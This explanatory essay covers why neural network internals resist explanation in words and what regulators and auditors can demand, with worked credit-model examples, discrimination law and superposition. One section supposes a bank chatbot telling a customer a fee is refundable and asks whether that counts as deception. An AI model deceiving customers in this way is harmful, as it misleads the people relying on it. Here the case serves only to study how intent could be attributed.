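# Why neural network internals resist explanation in words, and what regulators and auditors can demand

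## What is a propositional explanation, and what does a neural network contain?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. Some lenders use neural networks to score loan applications, some employers use them to rank candidates, and the large language models behind chatbots are neural networks that produce text. The people affected by the results usually want an explanation in words, as do the regulators and auditors who check the systems. An engineer can often see every number in a network and still be unable to give one. How fully anyone can explain a network in words depends first on what such an explanation is and what the network contains.

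Someone who is refused a car loan expects a reason such as a missed payment last year or debts too large for her income. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes sample refusal notices for lenders, and the checklist in its *Appendix C to Part 1002* words these reasons as "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income". The reasons on the notice must be the factors the lender actually used, so it may not just tick the nearest box. For example, a lender that looks only at references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

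Suppose this lender scores applications with a neural network. An engineer who opens the network's file to look for the factors finds thousands or millions of numbers, such as 0.8134, −1.207 and 0.0052, but no line about missed payments.

### Statements that can be true or false

A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, the thing that is true or false. "It is raining" and "Il pleut" state the same proposition. Philosophers also use the word for the objects of belief and the meanings of sentences, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* cites David Lewis's suspicion that no single thing could fill all these roles. The first role is the one that matters for explanations.

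A propositional explanation is made of statements that can be true or false. "The bank refused the loan because the applicant missed two payments" contains three: the bank refused the loan, the applicant missed two payments, and the missed payments caused the refusal. The applicant can check the payments against her own records. To check the causal claim, she would have to examine how the lender's procedure works or find out what it would have done with a different record. Most of the difficulty in explaining neural networks is with causal claims like this one.

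People who ask for an explanation want propositions in terms they already use, such as payments and debts. A whole network could be written out as billions of true propositions like "the weight in row 12 is −1.207", but these don't use such terms.

A propositional attitude is a state, such as believing or wanting, that is directed at a proposition. A human loan officer may believe that the applicant will default and want the bank to avoid the loss, and these two attitudes together explain the refusal. The attitude matters as much as the proposition. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) urges researchers to identify such attitudes from a network's internals. He gives the example of an AI system that might believe that lenders often turn down members of some group, or might have this as its goal. An auditor would react very differently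 to the two cases, even though the topic is the same.

A propositional explanation need not mention an attitude such as a belief, though. "The heating came on because the room fell below 18 degrees" is true or false whether or not thermostats believe anything. Similarly, a lender can give a true reason for refusing a loan without deciding whether its software has a mind. That question is harder to set aside with a language model that carries out long tasks by itself, because people ask what the system was trying to do.

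### Weights, activations and layers

A network receives its input as a list of numbers. In a credit model, each number is the value of a variable, such as income or months at the current address. In a language model, software first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a list of numbers for each token.

The basic component of a network is a unit, which multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. With incoming numbers 2 and 3, weights 0.5 and −1, and a constant of 1, the sum is 1 − 3 + 1 = −1. The unit then applies a fixed function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged, so ReLU(−1) = 0 and ReLU(4) = 4. The result is the unit's activation. Units that work side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the incoming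 numbers of the next, until the last layer produces the output. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

Without ReLU, or some other function whose graph is not a straight line, extra layers would add nothing to a network. If one layer computes y = 2x + 1 and the next computes 3y − 4, the two together compute 6x − 1, which a single layer could compute. Any stack of such layers reduces to one layer in the same way. ReLU prevents this by setting negative numbers to zero, which allows the network to treat one range of inputs differently from another.

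Training fixes the weights, including the constants, so they are the same for every applicant, while the network computes new activations for each application. Chalmers draws a parallel with people. Someone who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a standing belief like that would correspond to something in the weights, while a judgment the person is making now would correspond to activations. The distinction matters in an audit whether or not the parallel holds. To find out why a lender's model refused a particular applicant, an auditor needs both the weights and her application exactly as the model received it, because reproducing the activations behind her score requires both.

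### Training

The weights usually start as random numbers, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them. The program runs the network on an example with a known answer, measures the error, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

To see one training step with a single weight, suppose the score is w × x and a past borrower with x = 1 defaulted, so the right score is 1. If w is 0.2, the squared error is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. The slope of the error is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, so raising w lowers the error. With a step size of 0.1, the program raises w by 0.16 to 0.36, and the squared error falls to about 0.41. Training repeats this for all the weights over very many examples. Language models are trained the same way, at first with the next token of existing text as the known answer.

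No one writes a rule such as "refuse applicants who have missed a payment" during this process. If the finished network behaves as though it followed one, the adjustments happened to produce that behaviour. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that such systems are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he borrows from his colleague Chris Olah. He contrasts them with ordinary software, such as a food delivery app that lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that function in. When a language model summarises a financial document, its developers cannot say precisely why it produced some words rather than others.

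People still make decisions when building a network. Amodei notes that developers set its general architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. A lender also picks the input variables, decides what counts as a default in its old records, and sets the score above which it refuses a loan. The people who made these choices can be asked for their reasons, but nobody chose the weights that training produces.

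### A network that fits into a sentence

Some networks do translate into words. Imagine a lender that records two facts about each applicant. Let x1 = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and 0 otherwise. Let x2 = 1 if the applicant's debt exceeds half of their income, and 0 otherwise. The network has one hidden unit,

h = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2),

and its output is a score of 1 − h. The lender refuses if the score is above 0.5. There are only four possible applicants:

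| Missed payment (x1) | High debt (x2) | 1 − x1 − x2 | h | Score (1 − h) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |

In the last row, ReLU lowers the score of an applicant with both marks from 2 to 1, the same score as an applicant with one mark. The score therefore shows whether an applicant has any marks, but not how many.

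The sentence "refuse if either mark is present" describes the whole network exactly, and anyone can confirm it by checking the four rows. The hidden unit also has a plain meaning, since h is 1 when the applicant has a clean record and 0 when she does not. But when an applicant has both marks, the table does not determine which of them to name as the reason, and methods that score the input variables can give different answers.

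The translation succeeds because the people who designed the application form gave x1 and x2 their meanings, and the meaning of h follows from those in one step. It also succeeds because there are few enough cases to check them all.

### The same reading at full size

Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a fair example of a current large network. It has 2.8 trillion weights arranged in 93 layers, according to the company's description of the model, *Kimi K3*. Reading one weight per second would take nearly 89,000 years. The network uses about 104 billion of the weights for any one token, because it sends each token through only 16 of 896 blocks, known as experts, and the selection can change from one token to the next. It represents each token by 7,168 numbers in each layer. Over 93 layers, that makes 666,624 numbers per token, or about 333 million for a 500-token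 letter, not counting the intermediate results inside each layer.

Size is probably not the main obstacle to explaining a neural network in words. Lenders scored applicants numerically long before they had neural networks, and one of the CFPB's sample letters is for a lender that gives points for each item of information and refuses applicants with too few. The letter can list reasons such as "Insufficient bank references" because every number on a scorecard belongs to a named item. Even a scorecard with ten thousand items would be readable, though tedious.

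The hidden units of a trained network have no such names, so the first condition that made the small credit network readable is missing. A researcher has to guess what a unit stands for by observing which inputs raise or lower its activation. The guess is often untidy because a single unit tends to help represent many unrelated things, an effect of what researchers call superposition.

The second is missing too. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, which allows 25.6 billion different inputs of two tokens and roughly 10^52 of ten, too many for anyone to check one by one. A sentence such as "the model declines to give dosage advice" may be a good summary of what testers saw, but it is still a generalisation from a sample.

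Credit and hiring models of realistic size fall somewhere between the two. Their input variables usually have names, unlike their hidden units. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are about a billion possible applicants, and a computer could score them all to produce a complete table of the model's behaviour. The table would help an applicant only if it could be reduced to a short rule, and training for accuracy does not guarantee that such a rule exists.

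### Publishing the arithmetic, predicting the output, giving reasons

Debates about transparency tend to treat these three as one. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro available for anyone to download in November 2026. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. A release like this discloses a model's arithmetic about as fully as possible. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and look at every activation, which helps outside testers. But a user who wants to know why the model recommended one investment over another will not find the reason in the files.

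Predicting a model's decisions is different from explaining them, and it does not require knowing the model's arithmetic. A broker who has sent a lender a thousand applications may guess the next decision quite well without having seen the model. Someone who has the weights can do better by running the application through a copy of the model, which predicts the decision correctly but gives no insight into it.

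Chalmers considers the objection that once we have every computational step, talk of beliefs, goals or reasons adds nothing to the explanation. He partly agrees, since he expects an account in terms of algorithms to predict better in many cases. But he replies that such an account may be too hard for people to follow, may miss generalisations, and would not tell us why the system acted as it did. The last point is the most open to dispute, because someone who has followed the two sums in the small credit network seems to know fully why the applicant was refused. The first point is stronger, because nobody can follow 104 billion weights per token. For a large model, the complete account exists but does not work as an explanation for anyone.

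Giving a reason means stating something true about how an output came about, in terms the listener understands. A reason can meet this standard without letting the listener predict how the output would change if the inputs did. For example, the CFPB does not require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" rather than the more informative "too short a period of residence." An applicant who receives that notice has a true reason but still cannot work out whether another year at the same address would change the result.

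A reason can also sound plausible but be false. The lender with the two-variable network could tick "Length of employment" on the checklist, and the applicant might well believe it, particularly if she had just changed jobs. But employment is not one of the network's inputs, and one line of arithmetic is enough to show the mistake. The same false statement would be much harder to catch in a model that takes employment as an input along with a few hundred other variables.

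## What do law, science and ethics each require of an explanation?

Law, science and ethics require different things of an explanation, so one that is true and easy to understand can still be useless to the person who asked for it. Roughly speaking, law requires an explanation that helps someone contest a decision, as an applicant whom a lender has turned down may want to do. Science requires one that lets a researcher understand how the lender's model works well enough to predict what it would do in an untried case. Ethics requires one that addresses questions a member of parliament might ask, such as whether lenders should decide this way at all and who is responsible for the results.

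In law, an explanation has to give reasons that the affected person can contest and a court can review. Someone may need to know how a decision about her was made so that she can, for example, challenge or appeal it (Zerilli, *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*). Legal explanations usually serve a further purpose. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that most legal and policy goals require a way to check the basis of a decision against norms such as due process or the ban on discrimination.

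A scientific explanation should support conclusions about what would have happened under other conditions, which Nguyen (2026) calls counterfactual reasoning in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*. Ideally, an explanation of a network describes its mechanism, meaning which parts do what, in enough detail for a researcher to predict the effect of changing an input or switching off a unit.

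Ethics requires a justification and someone who is answerable for it. An explanation does not necessarily provide either. Gilpin, Testart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations to Society* that a system can explain itself in terms the public understands without indicating who is responsible.

### A network that uses postcode

Imagine a lender whose network never receives an applicant's ethnicity. It has two inputs: m = 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, and p = 1 if her postcode is in a district called Northside. Its one hidden unit is

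h = ReLU(m + p − 1),

and the lender refuses if h is above 0.5. The unit is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the lender refuses people from Northside who have missed a payment and approves everyone else.

Suppose that 1,000 people from an ethnic minority and 1,000 from the majority apply. A quarter of each group has missed a payment, and that share is the same in every area, but most of the minority applicants live in Northside.

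| Group | Applicants | Live in Northside | Refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| Majority | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 5% |

The two groups have equally good payment records, and the lender refuses one of them four times as often.

The formula for h fully meets the scientific standard. It gives the right decision for every applicant and correctly predicts that changing p from 1 to 0 turns a refusal into an approval. But it doesn't show whether a lender may treat Northside differently or who put postcode into the model.

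A refusal letter that names a missed payment and the applicant's address better meets the legal standard. The applicant can show that she paid on time or moved away last year, and a court can consider whether an address is a lawful ground for refusal. The letter would not satisfy a researcher, though, because it omits how the two factors combine. A reader could wrongly conclude that a missed payment counts against applicants wherever they live.

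The lender's chief executive might also say publicly that the board approved the use of postcode because defaults in Northside have been high, and that she takes responsibility for that decision. This is a justification, good or bad, and a specific person answers for it. But it doesn't help an applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment, and nobody could use it to predict an individual decision.

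### Was the refusal "because of" ethnicity?

Suppose the lender refuses a minority applicant from Northside with one missed payment. If we change only her ethnicity, the network receives the same two numbers and the lender still refuses her, so by this test ethnicity made no difference. But if she had been born into the majority and lived where majority applicants tend to live, there is an 80% chance that she would have lived outside Northside, where the lender would have approved her. Both answers are correct because "because of" can refer to either test, and we can't determine which meaning to use by examining the network's arithmetic.

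Discrimination law has two categories that correspond loosely to these two tests. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) draws them as arrows. A direct arrow from the protected characteristic to the decision is disparate treatment in US terms, or direct discrimination in EU terms. If the influence passes through something else, such as a postcode, the paper suggests it is disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in the EU. By this account, the lender is in the second category.

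The picture leaves out purpose, however. According to *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), US lawyers first used "proxy discrimination" for people who chose a stand-in because of its link to a protected group. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) stresses that the ban on disparate treatment covers statistical discrimination as well as prejudice. A lender that added Northside to its model to avoid a minority would be in serious legal trouble, even if it sincerely believed that that minority's members default more. Another lender might have added Northside because a factory there had closed, and the two models could have identical weights and identical activations for every applicant.

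In 2015, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a very similar problem that involved no software, in a case known as *CHEZ* after the Bulgarian electricity company involved (Open Society Justice Initiative, 2018). In mainly Roma districts, the company put meters on pylons six to seven metres up, where customers could hardly read them. Elsewhere, the meters were less than two metres above the ground. The company said it wanted to stop tampering and illegal connections. The complainant, Ms Nikolova, ran a business in one of the mainly Roma districts and was not Roma, but the court held that the law protected her too.

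The court ruled that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the inhabitants. It left that finding to the Bulgarian court but listed facts that could support it. The company placed its meters high up only in districts known to be mainly Roma, and in other cases it had asserted that Roma were mainly responsible for the tampering. When asked for evidence of the damage, it replied that the damage was common knowledge. If such facts raised a presumption of discrimination, the company would have to prove that its reasons were objective and had nothing to do with ethnicity.

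A court that treated the lender the same way would want emails, meeting minutes, default figures for Northside, and records of whether anyone had tried other variables. The value of h would help little, because the court would want to know why people adopted and kept the rule.

Even if the lender's reasons turned out to be innocent, it could still have discriminated indirectly under the *CHEZ* judgment. Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral-looking criterion puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, unless the lender can show a legitimate aim and means that are appropriate and necessary. The refusal rates of 20% and 5% are good evidence of the disadvantage, and anyone with the decisions and the applicants' ethnicity can calculate them without examining the network's internals. The border between direct and indirect discrimination is debated, and McCrudden, in *The New Architecture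 of EU Equality Law after CHEZ*, asks whether the judgment redefined both.

In the United States, the answer depends on the type of loan. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* notes that a rule of April 2026 removed the "effects test" from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and stated that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives July 21, 2026 as the effective date and reports that the agency now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Disparate impact liability still exists for home loans under the Fair Housing Act, and under some state laws, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains. The gap in refusal rates would therefore not by itself breach the federal credit regulation if the loans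 were for cars, but it could still lead to a federal claim if they were mortgages.

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, finds no clear legal test in the US for variables that stand in for race, and proposes one that favors whichever of two equally accurate models has variables with less total proxy power. Existing law may be easy to satisfy, which is part of the motive for such a test. A practice with a disparate impact can be lawful if the business needs it, and *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) reports the argument that a model's predictive success will usually count as such a need.

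*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* goes further and argues that some use of proxies by algorithms is direct discrimination. It borrows a distinction between proxy capacity (roughly, whether a variable could stand in for a protected characteristic) and proxy use (whether the model relies on it in that role). In the example, postcode has the capacity, since 80% of the applicants from Northside belong to the minority and only 20% of those from elsewhere do. Use is harder to establish. The unit adds p to m in the same way whether defaults in Northside follow ethnicity or the factory closure, so telling these apart requires data about Northside. In a larger network, a probe might recover ethnicity from the activations, but that too would show only capacity.

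### "Intend" and "deceive"

The electricity company's managers could hold beliefs about Roma customers and act on them. Asking whether the unit h intended to exclude a minority seems pointless, because it only adds two numbers and subtracts one. The question of intent comes more naturally with a language model. If a bank's chatbot tells a customer that a fee is refundable when it isn't, she might ask whether it deceived her.

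Deceiving someone usually means telling her something you believe is false so that she will believe it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that a fee is refundable. If it didn't believe the fee was non-refundable, it made a mistake, and if it did "believe" this but had no aim of misleading her, it failed in some other way. Calling the statement deception therefore presupposes two propositional attitudes, a belief and an aim. We attribute such attitudes to people every day without knowing anything about their neurons. Nguyen observes that artificial systems are less readily explained this way, which leaves a gap between their low-level mechanisms and descriptions of their behaviour.

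Activations might narrow the gap. An engineer could find a pattern that appears whenever a fee is non-refundable, including in this conversation, which would be evidence that the model did not simply lack the information. The engineer would still need a theory of when stored information amounts to a belief and when a tendency amounts to an aim, and Nguyen warns that several plausible explanations may fit the same behaviour. A regulator can sometimes avoid the problem by writing a rule that depends only on whether the statement was false and whether a customer relied on it.

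### Refused rather than whom?

Law, science and ethics also leave open how much to tell a particular person. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) starts from how people explain things to each other. Everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning they give the reason one thing happened rather than another. They are also selective, because people pick one or two causes out of many, and social, because the speaker fits them to what the listener already knows and the listener can argue back. The psychological evidence comes mainly from the review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which concludes that people ask only for contrastive explanations and that complete ones are too great a burden.

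Most technical methods, by contrast, produce a simplified model of the network. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare these models to Newtonian physics, which works well for everyday engineering but fails at very large and very small scales. An engineer who knows the limits of such a model can use it safely, but it may mislead an applicant who doesn't.

The contrastive approach is easy to apply to the postcode network, but the answer depends on which applicants are compared. The lender can explain why it refused an applicant and not her neighbour, who also lives in Northside, by saying that she missed a payment. But her colleague across town also missed a payment and was not refused, and the difference between those two is that she lives in Northside. Both explanations are true, but only the second would make her suspect discrimination, and a lender that chooses the comparison can always choose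 the neighbour. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that an explainer may steer people away from contesting a decision, for example by naming an acceptable factor such as postcode that stands in for a protected one. They propose a dialogue, in which the applicant can ask about her colleague.

Selbst and Barocas have a deeper objection to explanations that tell people what would have changed the result. These help people get better results under the existing rules but leave the rules unquestioned, and so move responsibility for bad outcomes from the designers to the people affected. The applicant, for example, learns that she should move house. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability 'Bait and Switch'*, reject after-the-fact explanations of opaque models as "fool's gold". They would rather use models that people can read directly where these are suitable, and accept some loss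 of accuracy. This would end many arguments about what a model did, but the argument over "because of" arose even with the postcode network, which is as readable as a model can be.

### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas call a model inscrutable when its rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for anyone to follow. They call it nonintuitive when people can follow the rules but cannot make sense of why they hold. The postcode network is nonintuitive, because people can follow its rules but it is unclear why a missed payment should matter in Northside and nowhere else.

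Those who want readable models usually hope that experts will spot bad rules on sight, but experts can do this only sometimes. Selbst and Barocas describe a medical model that associated asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because patients with asthma went to hospital sooner and got more attention there, but any doctor could see the danger of relying on it. Selbst and Barocas then ask what a doctor should think if the model had linked survival to skin cancer instead. The link could be an accident of the data or a discovery, and the doctor could not tell which by intuition.

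People can also find almost any explanation intuitive. In another well-known case, researchers found that a model was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. While writing about it, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and concluded that the story would have sounded just as convincing with the animals swapped. They therefore want developers to document how they built a model, including which options they rejected and why, so that others can judge whether the developers took proper care.

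The best reply comes from legal scholars whom Selbst and Barocas criticise. Pauline Kim would make a model unlawful if it has a disparate impact and nobody can say why its variables matter. James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich discuss a hiring model that uses musical taste, and would presume that such a variable stands in for a protected group unless the employer shows otherwise. Selbst and Barocas answer that some unknown but legitimate trait might explain both musical taste and job performance. That is possible, but it shows only that the stricter rule would forbid some valid models. Under the looser rule, the minority in Northside is disadvantaged by a pattern that nobody understands, however careful the paperwork. For decisions as important as loans and jobs, the presumption against the lender or employer seems the better default.

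### How much explanation is enough?

Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) argue in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* that the right amount of explanation depends on the context. They would first look at the audience, the possible harm and the law, then at the available techniques, and then choose a level of explanation whose benefits to society exceed its costs. In their example, a semi-autonomous car fails to slow down for a cyclist. The driver needs to know at once that the car hasn't recognised the cyclist, so that she can brake. An investigator needs detailed records of the whole decision process, which would overwhelm the driver.

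It is hard to object to fitting an explanation to its audience. Limiting explanations because of their cost is easier to challenge, because the costs fall largely on the firm and the benefits on people with little say in the matter. Some also argue that dignity entitles people to reasons, whatever the balance of costs. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has this inherent value, but add that it doesn't automatically outweigh everything else or settle what kind of explanation to give. Discrimination law sets a firmer limit. In *CHEZ*, the court said that a company's refusal to disclose information must not be allowed to defeat the purpose of the law. A lender that kept no records because they are expensive should not benefit from their absence.

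Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, thinks that demands for complete explainability rest on a mistake about how networks arise. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he describes them as emergent orders that, like Friedrich Hayek's markets, result from human action but not human design. He also draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what some systems do is to run them. If that is true of networks, Ball expects a trade-off between how powerful they are and how well people can interpret them, and he predicts that rules requiring perfect explainability will age badly. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, reaches a similar view from the philosophy of language. An explanation, like a map, has to leave things out, which he illustrates with Jorge Luis Borges's story of a map as large as the empire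 it shows, which later generations found useless.

Ball is probably right that a network can't be explained completely, but a court seldom needs a complete explanation, and Ball allows that networks may prove interpretable enough for regulators and auditors. Nobody can explain every price in a market, yet courts find that particular firms have fixed particular prices. Similarly, even if a network is irreducible, a court can establish whether postcode changed a lending decision, because the check takes only two runs of the model with different postcodes. The court can also ask the lender's staff why they included postcodes.

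## Why do a network's internal numbers not map onto sentences?

Running a lender's model twice is enough to show whether postcode changed a decision, but not what happened inside the network between input and output. Some questions depend on that. An investigator of the bank chatbot's mistake about a fee, for example, may want to know whether the correct information was present in the network at the time. There are several separate problems with trying to read the network by watching each hidden unit until its meaning becomes clear and compiling the meanings into a dictionary.

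### Facts without an address

A very small network illustrates one of the reasons. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge whether each of sixteen propositions was true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". They encoded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Training ended when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not among the training examples.

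This network has 73 weights, counting constants, but an engineer will not find any one place that holds the fact that dogs have fur. When that proposition goes in, the four hidden units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12, and all four contribute to the answer. Changing any weight that leads to the output would shift the answers to all sixteen propositions. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many places throughout, so the second was not just the old weights with something added.

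### Units that respond to unrelated things

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical unit that would be easy to read. Its activation is high at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering it moves the model's output towards or away from blue things. Many real units are instead polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to two or more concepts that people would consider unrelated. Changing such a unit's activation affects the model's behaviour on each of those concepts.

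Sometimes the trouble is only in the choice of axes. Suppose that m = 1 if an applicant has missed a payment, d = 1 if she has high debt, and two units have the activations

u1 = 0.6m + 0.8d

u2 = 0.8m − 0.6d.

Both units respond to both facts, so neither has a plain meaning. But 0.6u1 + 0.8u2 is exactly m, and 0.8u1 − 0.6u2 is exactly d. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rotation like this makes units polysemantic without losing any information. In such a case the meaning belongs to a direction, which is a particular weighted sum of units. Researchers call a direction that stands for something a feature. The plan would still work with a dictionary of directions, provided the directions are at right angles to each other, as these two are.

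### Three features in two dimensions

A layer of two units has room for only two directions at right angles. If a network stores a third feature there, the features' directions have to overlap, an arrangement called superposition. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

Suppose feature 1 is a missed payment, feature 2 is high debt and feature 3 is a recent change of address, and that their directions are 120 degrees apart:

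- Feature 1: (1, 0)
- Feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of directions has a cosine of −0.5. The network stores an applicant by adding up the directions of the features she has. We read a feature by multiplying each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results.

| Active features | Stored numbers | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
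|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With only one feature active, ReLU sets the negative readings to zero and the result is correct. With features 1 and 2 active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. With all three active, the stored numbers are the same as for an applicant with a clean record, so no method of reading them can tell the two applicants apart. A different arrangement of the directions would not help much, because a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that among any three directions in two dimensions, at least one pair has a cosine with an absolute value of at least 0.5.

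Training can still favour such an arrangement if the features are rarely active together. Shi and colleagues work through a case with two features and a single unit, which stores the first feature minus the second. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other. A network that stored only the first and always treated the second as absent would be wrong on one input in 100. The shared unit, read with ReLU, is wrong only when both features are present, on one input in 10,000. The advantage shrinks as features become more common. Superposition therefore helps a credit model with a few common risk factors less than it helps a language model, since most things a text could mention are absent from any given text.

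### The same packing in 4,096 dimensions

*Math for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the thousands of dimensions in a layer of a large model with the millions of concepts the network seems to have. A high-dimensional space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than the two-dimensional example suggests. The cosine between two random directions in n dimensions has a typical size of 1/√n, which is 1/64, or about 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, and we should expect fewer than a hundred of these to have a cosine above 0.1 in absolute value.

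One active feature therefore barely changes the reading of another. When many are active, their effects partly cancel, so the total error grows only with the square root of their number. With 100 features active at strength 1, the typical error in a reading is 10/64, or about 0.16, so a feature that is present will usually still read close to 1.

An error of this size is harmless when an engineer checks one feature, but not when she wants a complete list. If the layer has a million features, about 700 of the absent ones would read above 0.5 by chance. A list of every feature above 0.5 would then have about 800 entries, of which only 100 would be correct. These figures assume random directions, which training need not produce, so real figures could be better or worse. She could do better by searching for the few features that together add up to the observed activations, which is roughly the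 aim of sparse autoencoders. In the theoretical models that Shi and colleagues review, the width needed for such a search grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features, while reading each feature with a fixed weighted sum needs a width that grows nearly with the square of that number.

Superposition definitely occurs in small trained networks, as *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) notes, but Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis in large language models. Polysemantic units are weak evidence for it, because rotation also produces them and they can arise even when a network has enough units for all its features. Barez and colleagues also list cases in which a network's representation is not a single direction, so even a perfect dictionary of directions would be incomplete.

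### Degrees, context and missing words

Activations are hard to translate into sentences because an activation can be any number, while a sentence is true or false. Ramsey and colleagues counted outputs above 0.9 as "true" and those below 0.1 as "false", but nothing in the network determines what an output of 0.6 means. Some graded numbers do have a natural translation, such as a person's 25% confidence that it will rain, which philosophers call a credence. But a value of 0.6 along the direction for missed payments might mean that the model is 60% confident, that the applicant missed a small payment and not a large one, or that another feature is interfering. Each reading gives a different sentence, and an engineer who moves the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 gets a different list of "facts" from the same activations.

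A language model's internal numbers for a word depend on context. The word "bank" can refer to a lender or the side of a river. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain that a model starts from the same list of numbers for a token wherever it appears, and then each layer updates the list using the tokens before it. The numbers at "bank" differ from one text to the next, so a dictionary with one entry per word would not work. A direction representing "financial institution" may be more stable across texts.

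The meaning of an activation can depend on what the network's inputs are connected to in the outside world. In the postcode network, p = 1 means "lives in Northside" only because the lender's form assigns that code to that district. If a software update swapped Northside's code with another district's, the weights and the activations for p = 1 would stay the same, but the sentence "she lives in Northside" would now be false. Chalmers discusses the general form of this problem, which philosophers call externalism, and suggests including facts about the environment in the interpretation. An auditor of a credit model therefore needs the lender's data documentation as well as the model's weights.

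Some of what a network computes may have no name in any human language. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information, whether or not people can describe it. A hidden unit in a credit model might respond to a mixture of account age, recent enquiries and time of day that predicts default but matches no idea a loan officer has ever had. Engineers could name it, but the name would not help an applicant unless someone defined it in terms she knew. Nobody knows how common such concepts are, because most research has looked for ones that people readily understand.

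### Can a network hold beliefs one at a time?

Ramsey and colleagues built their small network to support a claim about the mind. They argue that everyday psychology treats beliefs as having three properties, together called propositional modularity. Beliefs are functionally discrete, so a person can gain or lose one while the rest stay the same. Beliefs also have meaning, and they cause other beliefs and actions.

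"Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology" (1990) uses the example of Inspector Clouseau. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and concludes that the butler is lying, though either belief would have been enough. We normally assume that there is a fact about which of them he used. A lender's refusal notice rests on the same assumption when it lists some factors as the reasons and leaves out others. In the paper's network, it has no clear sense to ask which propositions produced an answer, because every answer depends on weights that also encode the other propositions.

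Ramsey and colleagues argued that if human memory works like that network, then beliefs do not exist, just as chemists found that phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, does not exist. They did not claim that human memory does work this way. But a language model certainly is a network with widely spread weights, so part of the condition is met in its case.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that facts are inseparable because they are spread out across a network. Ramsey and colleagues considered a word processor that scatters the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory but can still delete that sentence alone. They conceded that a hidden encoding of this kind in a network would seriously undermine their argument, and left it to critics to find one. Features are a good candidate. In the rotated example above, both units help encode both facts,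 yet subtracting (0.6, 0.8) from the activations removes the missed payment and leaves the high debt unchanged.

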